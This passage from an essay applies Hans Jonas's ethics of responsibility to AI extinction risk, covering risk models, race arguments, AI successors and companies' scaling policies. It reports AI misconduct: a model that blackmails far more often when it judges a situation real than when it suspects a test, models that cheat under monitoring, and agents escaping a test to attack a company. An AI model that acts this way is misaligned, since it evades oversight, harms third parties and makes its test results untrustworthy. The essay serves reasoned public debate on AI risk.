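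So the danger seems serious enough for Jonas's rule on forecasts to apply. Somebody has described a mechanism, experiments support its early steps, and nobody has ruled out the later ones by calculation, the way Bethe and his colleagues ruled out igniting the atmosphere. This evidence falls well short of showing that disaster is likely.

### Does the warning serve the people who give it?

Bareis and colleagues also argue that powerful companies talk up superintelligence to raise their own value. A company that warns of AI escaping control while selling AI is certain to get attention from journalists and politicians. Attention is limited, so a parliament that focuses on extinction has less left for the market power of a few firms, public dependence on private infrastructure, and police use of AI against vulnerable groups. The review borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would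 be nice to have compared with the actual agonies of the present.

The commercial motive is a reason to discount what chief executives say. But it doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to warn people, and it doesn't affect whether the mechanism works. It also counts against the companies by Jonas's standards, since he never allowed anyone to stake everything others have for personal advantage. If the critics are right about the motive but wrong that the danger is speculative, this is the worst kind of wager he considered.

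The complaint about distraction is stronger as practical politics. Jonas's older duties of justice still apply, so a government that neglected biased policing because it was busy with superintelligence would be failing those duties. But the two concerns overlap. Bareis and colleagues want regulators to look at who owns AI systems, what the systems depend on and how institutions use them. Those facts also determine who could gamble with humanity and whether anyone could stop them.

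### Writers who apply Jonas to AI

Jonas published his book long before these systems existed, and the few works that connect him with AI extinction mostly draw on his foundations or his rule on forecasts. *The Threat of Extinction and the Value of Humanity* (2024), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's annual meeting, rereads him in light of the industry's warnings. It mainly argues that people need something like his sense of responsibility before they will take a threat to future generations seriously. In its view, arguments from the value of happy lives, or from the final value of humanity, give weaker reasons. But it also doubts that Jonas could ignore the quality of future lives, because if human suffering and evil outweighed everything good about people, it would be hard to explain why there must be human beings in particular. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) takes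 from Jonas the reason why people must secure a future for humanity, and from Parfit the tools for reasoning about it. Neither work tests AI against Jonas's conditions for a permissible wager.

Henriques comes closest to a verdict. He defends Yudkowsky's 2023 Time magazine article, which called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He says he isn't competent to defend it on technical grounds and relies instead on the heuristics of fear. He argues that continuing if the critics of AI are right would kill everyone and prevent later generations from existing, while stopping if the enthusiasts are right would only pause technology and competition between firms. He concludes that a possibility of destruction alone justifies a halt until there are enough data to dispel the bad forecasts.

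This argument has the same weakness as Pascal's wager, whose form it shares, because a bare possibility of disaster would justify halting almost anything. It therefore needs serious grounds for believing that the danger is real, a technical question Henriques leaves to others. He also understates the harm a pause could do, since people might die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. On Jonas's principles these deaths can't outweigh a danger to the species, but an honest comparison has to include them. Henriques doubts that anyone will take the advice, because he thinks it is now easier to imagine the end of the world than a brake on capital and technology.

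### Can people take the step back?

In the Time article, which Henriques quotes at length, Yudkowsky argued that people who get superintelligence wrong on the first try can't learn from their mistake, because they will be dead. In their book, he and Soares add that developers can test control methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but that those methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough.

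Optimists reply that progress comes in small steps. If each system is only a little more capable than the one before, its failures will be only a little worse, and developers can correct them in time. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much.

This reply is reasonable as long as failures show up while they are still small. The blackmail experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of trials when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in under 7% when it stated that it was being tested. If a system's behavior depends on whether the situation looks like a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave outside tests.

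Some steps are irreversible even without a superintelligence. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Torres describes, without endorsing it, the extreme case of a machine that processes information millions of times faster than a brain, to which a person reaching to unplug it would seem to take centuries.

The slower kind of momentum that worried Jonas lies between these cases. A hospital can stop using an AI system in its first week, but after ten years it may have no staff who remember how to do the work, and switching off the system would then endanger patients.

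Irreversibility is therefore a feature of the whole venture more than of any one model. Each new model may be a modest step that its developer could withdraw, and perhaps no engineer will ever face a decision that looks like staking humanity's existence. But the companies have announced where they intend these steps to lead. If they can't tell in advance which step will be irreversible, they can't defend each one by pointing out that the last was safe.

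### Improvement or rescue?

Developers promise faster cures, cheap energy and abundance. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that AI could compress the next fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. A patient with an incurable illness would rightly call that a rescue. But even a cure for every cancer would be an improvement for the species, not a rescue, as with the embryo program, so Jonas's ban would apply in full.

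In a 2015 interview that Torres quotes, Altman put the commercial version of the bargain bluntly when he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime there will be great companies." He was probably joking, and it would be unfair to treat the remark as a business plan. Still, TheCollector is right to recall Jonas's contrast between arrogance and necessity in an article about AI. It is hard to name anything people need that only a superintelligence could give them, unless humanity is already in danger from something else. Some developers claim that it is, for instance from less careful rivals, and that claim needs to be examined separately.

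### Russian roulette with other people's lives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has said in interviews that AI companies are playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth without their permission. David Benatar used almost the same image for having children, where the gun is also aimed at someone else. The comparison fits AI better, because most children are later glad to have been born, while nobody would be glad that AI had killed them.

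A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17% chance of killing when the trigger is pulled. That is below Amodei's figure for things going really badly and above Ord's for existential catastrophe. Much smaller risks can accumulate to a similar level. If each of twenty successive generations of AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, roughly the same as the risk from pulling the trigger once.

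The comparison with Russian roulette is unfair in two respects. A player of Russian roulette knows the odds, but nobody knows them for AI. The player also wins nothing useful, whereas the benefits of AI might reach nearly everyone. Jonas would say that the second difference doesn't matter, because no gain could justify staking humanity's existence.

Russell's objection rests on the idea that nobody may risk killing people without their consent, which is much more widely shared than any theory about humanity's duty to exist and doesn't depend on one. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs an even weaker moral premise, because they think building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and hardly any moral theory permits that. Jonas's rule adds something mainly for people who think the danger is real but small, since they might otherwise weigh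 the harms against the benefits and decide to go ahead.

There is little evidence that the public has agreed to this gamble. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or should never build it, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. A campaign group's wording can push up such numbers, and the survey covered one country. But the gap is large, and nobody has published a comparable survey in which most people accept the gamble.

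Using a chatbot to draft a letter isn't agreeing to a risk of extinction, and refusing to use one doesn't exempt anyone from that risk. This weakens the defense that hundreds of millions of people use the companies' products voluntarily, though a defender might add that elected governments permit the work. *It's Not the AI* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's warning and then recommends ten commandments for responsible users, such as checking a system's proposals before acting on them. Such precautions can protect a user from bad advice but not from a wager that a company makes for everyone.

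The appeal to governments is better, because a democracy can impose some risks on citizens who object. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause similarly said that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders." But a government speaks only for its own citizens, and a superintelligence built in California would also endanger people in Kenya and Peru. Jonas let a statesman presume the agreement of those he puts at risk only when he acts to save them from a terrible fate. Yudkowsky's article ended with the children, who did not choose this and did nothing wrong. Neither they nor the people who would be born after them can consent.

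### Losing control without dying out

AI might also leave everyone alive but no longer in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this could happen. Governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less and less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Each firm or ministry hands over a little more to save money, and people may eventually be unable to take anything back.

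Jonas's rule protects the essence of humanity as well as its existence. He granted that, for practical purposes, one might assume the species will survive and concentrate on keeping later people genuinely human. He thought the dangers to essence and to existence were generally the same, so that preventing the loss of essence would also prevent extinction. With AI, however, reducing the danger to existence can increase the danger to essence. Perfectly obedient systems would lower the risk of extinction, but people might then hand over their decisions even faster.

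Whether such a world would have lost the essence of humanity depends on what people could still do in it. Jonas wanted to protect that essence rather than humanity's primacy. Peasants under an absolute king had no say in government, but they still raised children, kept promises and answered for how they treated their neighbors. Even if humanity became the first civilisation to engineer "the end of its own primacy," as Al-Rodhan (2026) warns it may in *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, people could do the same while sharing the Earth with something cleverer.

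On the other hand, Jonas tied responsibility to power, and if no one were in charge of anything important, there would be little left to be responsible for. Ngono (2024) argues from Jonas's metaphysics and theology that AI can't be responsible, so its success increases the responsibility of human beings. If this is right, a society that lets machines decide doesn't transfer its responsibility to them, and nobody answers for the decisions they make.

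This already happens on a small scale when a bank clerk refuses a loan because the system has refused it, and neither she nor her manager can say why. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman used the term "adiaphorization" for the way actions stop being judged morally, and Wojewoda (2025) uses it in a study of AI that draws on Jonas. Grunwald, in *Digitalisierung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, applies Jonas's ideas to the gradual effects of digital technology on democracy, social cohesion, work and our idea of what a human being is. He notes that Jonas thought technology that works poses the greatest ethical problem, because the public notices its unwanted effects only slowly.

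The essence clause therefore covers gradual loss of control only in its extreme form. A country that relies on AI for its tax policy has lost some self-government, but later voters can recover it. The essence of humanity would be at stake if the loss were permanent and reached into ordinary life, so that people lost both the power to decide anything that matters and the habit of judging for themselves. Jonas would not accept their contentment as a justification.

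There may also be no moment when anyone places a bet. Extinction by a runaway system would be a failed gamble, but people could also lose control gradually because every product did what its makers promised. The rule on stakes fits the runaway system better. Jonas's more general imperative covers the gradual case, because it is about effects and applies whether or not anyone is gambling. That imperative is harder to enforce. A regulator can refuse permission for a dangerous experiment, but in the gradual case it would have to notice, among thousands of useful products, the one that takes away a decision people need to keep.

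## Do the arguments for taking the AI risk escape the rule?

Many people who think advanced AI could kill everyone still want someone to build it. Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, runs a company that is trying to build it. Anyone who holds both views has to reject some step of Jonas's reasoning. Some think a large enough benefit can justify staking humanity's existence. Others say that AI would save humanity from something worse, that rivals have already made the wager, or that machines could inherit whatever makes humanity worth protecting.

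### What is faster growth worth?

The claim that the gains are worth the risk denies Jonas's premise that the greatest good can never justify a total stake. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has put it into a precise form. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. In each year, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a chance δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). A planner who maximises expected welfare keeps the AI running until

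u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ.

Here u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year of consumption c, with death counted as zero, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from consuming slightly more. The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average annual consumption at about $40,000, so the ratio today is about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money.

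Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and admits that his values for δ are "completely made up." If δ is 1%, the AI should run until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to g/δ, which is 10. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption declines. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The AI then runs for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer, and carries a one in three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, it runs for four and a half years, raises consumption by 57%, and carries a 4% risk. With γ = 3, the risk is 2%. But if δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so nobody should switch the AI on in any of the three cases.

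In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
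|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth is worth so little because, with γ = 2, well-being has a ceiling. If the average American is at 6 on Jones's scale, the ceiling is at 7, so infinite wealth would add one point, and nobody should risk more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction for it. Ordinary growth would take people part of the way to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen.

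So if the only benefit is consumption, and γ is 2 or more, the model is nearly as strict in practice as Jonas. Ord's one in ten and Amodei's 25% are above the limits, although their figures include disasters that people would survive. Someone who shares those estimates can't defend taking the risk by pointing to economic growth, unless they think extra wealth matters a great deal to people who are already rich. Poor people have more to gain from growth, and Jones notes that they would be more willing to risk their lives for it.

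Longer lives change the answer because, as Jones says, mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units." An individual has no selfish reason to prefer a 10% chance of dying of heart disease to a 10% chance of dying along with everyone else. The planner therefore treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one in ten chance of extinction. Jones acknowledges that many people would judge these differently, which could lower his limits. Jonas certainly would judge them differently, since he let a statesman stake a nation, because other people would carry on, but not humanity.

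As the planner cares more about the future and the discount rate approaches zero, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls to zero, so a utilitarian calculation reproduces Jonas's ban. But if AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Jones illustrates why with a world in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the total years of life, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for it. This follows if years of life are all that matters. But for someone who cares whether humanity continues, doubling lifespans from a hundred years doesn't double what she values, because humanity already continues with the shorter lives.

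Even people who accept the method shouldn't conclude that companies may go ahead. In the model, society can only use the AI or give it up, but Jones notes that it may be better to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing, and his corrected code shows that a pause is sometimes optimal. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also points out that the usual American value of $10 million per life implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of national income per head.

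### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), whose earlier work did much to make extinction risk an academic subject, gives a more personal version of the argument. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes completely. "If nobody builds it, everyone dies," he writes, reversing Yudkowsky and Soares's title.

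His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, as long as x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

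Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 5%, people should launch immediately. If it starts at 20%, they should wait eight months, and if it starts at 50%, a little over nine years. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the last two waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years. In his more detailed models, the best time for a pause is usually after developers have built the system but before they release it, because researchers can then study the system itself.

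Bostrom's argument counts only people who are alive now. He says that he has left future generations for later work and that his results don't by themselves support any policy. But the argument seriously challenges Jonas's claim that technology offers improvement and not rescue, because a cure for ageing would rescue a woman of eighty from death by old age.

Abolishing death would not rescue humanity, because the species has always survived the deaths of its members. As with the program against cancer, Jonas's rule lets a patient stake her own life for a cure, but not humanity's existence. Jonas also doubted that abolishing death would be good. In his 1972 lecture, he said that a world without death would have to do without births, and so would have old age but no youth. A dying person may find little comfort in this argument, but the ban on staking humanity's existence doesn't depend on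 it.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Under his simplest model, a launch would then be worthwhile even if it were certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years (0.03 × 1,400), two more than without the launch. His later models, which allow for people's aversion to risk, would lower the acceptable share of deaths, but hardly anyone would compare such a launch to surgery.

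The timing results are also less favorable to haste than they look, even for people alive today. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Among eight billion people that makes 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 a day is only about 62 million. His formula implies that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk from AI has fallen to

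(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, r is about 0.105, and with Bostrom's death rate people should launch when the risk reaches about 19%. With the actual death rate, they should wait until it reaches about 6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly eleven years.

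### Who decides about the operation?

Surgeons need their patients' agreement. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that Bostrom treats the patient's own preferences as irrelevant and leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. People want more than years of good health. They may also want the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that an adviser can work out the trade-offs to help a patient choose without making the choice for her. He also thinks the actual decision will probably come from processes that are far from ideal.

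In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and his family. The driver is reckless, even though he asks the passenger first. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström guesses that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to a thousand. He doesn't demand unanimous consent, which would let any one person veto the project, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

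His guess about what people want may be wrong. Another reader in the discussion cited a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which most participants did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. More did when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. So people may care less about the distant future than Jonas did, at least until someone asks them to consider it.

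Bostrom's reply is fair within limits, but it means the comparison supports only offering the operation, not performing it. A patient who refuses a bypass keeps her remaining months, whatever the patient in the next bed decides. With superintelligence, everyone undergoes the operation, including people who refused it and healthy children with seventy years ahead of them. A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't give each patient a choice. The surgery argument therefore succeeds only if nothing matters beyond the lives of existing people, and even then its defenders have to explain why people willing to take the risk may impose it on others.

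### Rescue from other dangers

One can also accept Jonas's rule but argue that building AI falls under its emergency exception because it is more than a mere improvement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept an extinction risk of up to 2% from AI, because so many other things threaten humanity and AI might save it from them. He calls the highest such risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter." Bostrom similarly expects superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, and thinks the risk from other technologies is likely to grow.

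This is much closer to the asteroid case than to the embryo program. If other dangers could end humanity in any given year, and a successful AI would remove them, then waiting prolongs the risk of extinction as well as sacrificing comfort or years of life. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival might still want to launch.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the risk of launching AGI against the risk from other dangers while people wait. In this model, people should delay the launch as long as another year of safety work raises the odds of a safe launch by more than a year of other dangers lowers the odds of survival. If h is the yearly risk from other dangers, and safety work lowers the risk from AI at a constant rate r, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to h / (h + r).

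| Yearly extinction risk from other dangers | Acceptable AI risk if safety work removes 10% of it a year | Acceptable AI risk if safety work removes 1% of it a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.001% | about 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.1% | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.9% | about 9% |

Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. This happens easily only toward the bottom right of the table, where other dangers are large and safety research is slow.

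So the argument needs evidence about how large those dangers are. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. Natural dangers like asteroids therefore justify almost no risk from AI. Ord put the chance for engineered pandemics at one in thirty per century, or about one in 3,000 per year. That would justify an AI risk of about 0.3% if safety research makes good progress. But his pandemic estimate is an informed guess, and it includes disasters that people would survive. Preventing a pandemic that would kill half of humanity would not justify a risk of killing everyone.

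Defenders also have to show that AI would reduce these dangers rather than add to them. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) doubts this. He argued in a talk that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. An AI that obeyed its users perfectly could still help one of them design a plague. If he is right, AI built to reduce these dangers would increase them, at least until it had made defenses cheap and widely available.

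Finally, there must be no safer remedy. A government worried about engineered pandemics could restrict the sale of synthetic DNA, monitor sewage for new viruses and stockpile protective equipment. Software that only designs vaccines might also help, and it couldn't escape human control. These measures may not be enough, but a developer who invokes the emergency to justify building superintelligence has to show that it is the least dangerous option.

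Nobody has yet shown that humanity needs superintelligence to survive. If someone did, a follower of Jonas should be more ready to accept this reason for building it than any other, because it appeals to the survival of humanity, which he wanted to protect. If astronomers found an asteroid that was sure to destroy the Earth in twenty years, and only a superintelligence could work out how to stop it, refusing to build one would be the greater gamble.

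### If careful people don't build it, others will

Some developers say that what humanity needs rescuing from is another developer's AI. Suppose that reckless companies will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, with a 20% risk of extinction. A careful company could build it with a 10% risk, and has an even chance of finishing first. If it stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins, the risk is

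½ × 10% + ½ × 20% = 15%.

On this view, others, not the company, have already staked humanity's existence, and the company improves the odds. This contradicts Jonas's assumption that whoever takes the step is the one who puts humanity at risk. If people have a duty to choose the option with the lower extinction risk, the company should join.

The calculation depends on the words "whatever anyone else does," but a strong new competitor may make everyone hurry. If the race raises the reckless companies' risk to 28% and the careful company's to 16%, the total risk becomes 22%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

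There is some evidence both for and against cautious developers continuing their work. Bostrom warns that if they stop, the work may move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. He also likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, so a careful company would have little time for them. Its safety research may also speed up the race. Nielsen thinks much work on making AI obedient brings dangerous capabilities closer, and Binder points out that selfish developers would accept bigger gambles than humanity should. If a new technique cuts the risk from 40% to 15%, for example, a developer that had been too frightened to launch might go ahead.

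Suppose that five companies all reason this way. Each can truthfully say that the other four would carry on without it, but the five together can't say the same, because there is no sixth company in the lead. Each is also one of the rivals that the others cite as their excuse. If they all stopped, the danger would disappear, or at least be delayed until somebody slower caught up. Together they are staking humanity's existence for the sake of improvement, even if no single company could reduce the risk by leaving on its own.

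Looking at one decision at a time also hides how the risk accumulates. Häggström notes that if Aaronson's 2% were an acceptable risk for one new model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's model too. After 35 such releases, the probability of human extinction would be about 51% (1 − 0.98³⁵).

People who claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway are partly predicting this outcome and partly deciding it. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch criticizes leading proponents of AI for treating it as inevitable, and quotes Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build human-level AI. No single company can prevent superintelligence from being built, but companies and governments may be able to prevent it together by making agreements.

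The race argument can therefore excuse a particular company if its participation lowers the risk, but it can't justify the venture as a whole. The excuse also lapses once the company's rivals are willing to stop, so a company that relies on it can't consistently oppose an agreement for all of them to stop.

### Could machines take over responsibility?

Some people accept that AI might replace humanity but deny that this would destroy everything of value. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), arguing that if humans could create artificial beings with much better lives than their own, humans should make way for them. Häggström calls people who favor such a replacement "AI successionists."

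This argument is awkward for Jonas because it starts from his own premise that responsibility must have somebody to bear it. If a machine could recognise the claim of a vulnerable being and answer for how it treated that being, responsibility could outlast humanity. Jonas's imperative refers to "man," but his reasons for it apply to anyone capable of responsibility. Another species with that capacity, on Earth or elsewhere, was a remote possibility, but companies might build such a machine.

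In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, Jonas discussed torpedoes that steer themselves toward a target. Some scientists had called this behavior purposeful. Jonas objected that such a torpedo carries out a purpose without having one. Things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive, but nothing matters to a torpedo. If he was right, a machine without needs of its own can't care about anyone, and so can't be responsible.

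This is a good reason not to trust appearances. Language models learn from human writing how responsible people talk, and they would talk that way whether or not anything mattered to them. But it doesn't rule out that some machine could care. Even if caring began with metabolism on Earth, it may be able to begin in other ways, and a robot that had to find its own power and repair itself would have something like needs. Since nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is really responsible, relying on one to replace humanity would itself be a wager, and a wrong guess would leave no one to regret it.

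The AI that people fear is also unlikely to be a worthy successor to humanity. A system that destroys humanity while making toothpicks does not have the character of one. Developers trying to build a worthy successor would have to give it sound values, and if they could do that, they could presumably also build one that leaves people alive. A superintelligence that killed humans in order to replace them would also fail Jonas's test of responsibility, because they would be vulnerable beings in its power.

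Good successors wouldn't make killing humanity permissible either. Eight billion people would lose everything they have, and Jonas's ban on staking that for the sake of improvement applies even if someone else survives.

Jonas would find a peaceful handover to machines harder to condemn. Suppose people somehow established that certain machines were responsible beings, and everyone then freely decided to have no more children and leave the world to the machines. Nobody would be killed, and responsible beings would still exist. Jonas wrote that humanity must exist, but his main argument gives no reason to object in this case. Anyone who still objects needs a different reason, such as Frick's view that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, or the attachment to later generations that Scheffler describes.

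## What would the rule require of AI developers and governments?

Suppose an AI company is about to start a training run. Its current model writes most of the company's code, and the researchers expect the next one to be better than they are at designing AI systems. Their monitoring tools usually catch the current model when it cheats, but nobody knows whether they would catch the next one. The researchers can't show that the run is safe, and they disagree about how dangerous it is.

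Jonas's rule could require different things of AI developers and governments, depending on how we read it. Read as a literal ban, it forbids anyone to build a system that could end humanity. It could also require developers to prove that a system can't end humanity before they build it. If it is instead a duty to minimise extinction risk, how fast and under what conditions they may build AI depends on how risky the alternatives are.

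### One training run, three answers

The rule would require AI developers to judge a new model by what it could do, regardless of how it is likely to behave. They could not build a machine capable of killing everyone, even if they had good reason to expect it to obey them. Nobody can avoid every risk of extinction, but developers can refrain from building such a machine, just as physicists could have left a collider switched off. However, researchers don't know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it. To be sure of complying with the rule, they would have to stay well below the dangerous level and not start any training run that might reach it.

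The burden of proof also stops the run, but the laboratory could earn permission later. If it had to prove safety beyond all doubt, the burden of proof would amount to a ban, because any proof might contain a mistake. Engineers in dangerous industries use a weaker standard, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a system, and takes "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk. Somebody must therefore set a threshold for acceptable extinction risk. The laboratory can't yet meet even this weaker standard.

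It also faces a practical problem, because the best evidence about a model's behavior comes from the model itself, which doesn't exist before the run. One solution is to argue that the laboratory can contain whatever model the run produces. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, but concedes that isolation alone is not enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

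The duty to minimise risk requires the laboratory to compare starting the training run now with waiting, training a weaker model or giving up the project. If nobody else is close to building a comparable system, waiting is safer, so the duty forbids starting the run. If a more reckless company is a few months behind, starting might be the least dangerous option.

All three readings therefore imply that a laboratory without close rivals should not start the run. That conclusion could change with a weaker model under the ban, better evidence under the burden of proof, or worse alternatives under the duty to minimise.

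### Calls for prohibition

The closest proposal to a literal ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence anyone built anyway. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, as can people who unlawfully develop nuclear weapons.

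The bill covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which is the right kind of test for a ban. But it also covers systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might include models already on sale. Jonas's rule doesn't justify destroying a program that is good at many kinds of office work but cannot endanger humanity.

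The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, but the bill had some support inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Jonas likewise objected to bets that could win or lose everything.

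The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Under the statement, governments would not lift the prohibition until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in." The burden of proof would fall on the company that wants to build the system, and others would decide whether the company had met it.

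Jonas didn't impose the condition about public support. He thought that no amount of consent could justify staking humanity, and the statement is partly consistent with that view, since public enthusiasm can't replace scientific consensus. But it lets the public refuse a system that scientists consider safe, which addresses Stuart Russell's complaint that companies are gambling with people who never agreed. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or who measures public support. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb were about its yield. Still, the laboratory clearly meets neither condition.

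### What have the companies promised?

Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, came close to accepting a burden of proof. The company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast." In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer toward the Sirens. A pledge to pause is valuable for the same reason, since a company will be most tempted to continue when stopping is most expensive.

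People discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* online debated whether earlier commitments of this type had ever meant that a company would stop alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) largely settles this for Anthropic, because it describes the old commitments as applying regardless of what other developers did. It explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

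The new policy recommends that the whole industry accept something like a burden of proof. Developers should make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely before they go beyond certain levels of capability. Anthropic promises less for itself. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it has such an argument, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If all its competitors take strong precautions, it will also delay if necessary to match them. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but doesn't promise to. The policy would therefore permit it to start a training run without such an argument if a single close competitor were careless.

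Most of this reflects a duty to minimise risk. But Anthropic also publishes risk reports that consider whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, including existential threats. None of the three readings allows benefits to justify such threats.

OpenAI's rules have a similar exception that depends on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for systems that could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm. But The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the adjustment doesn't increase the overall risk.

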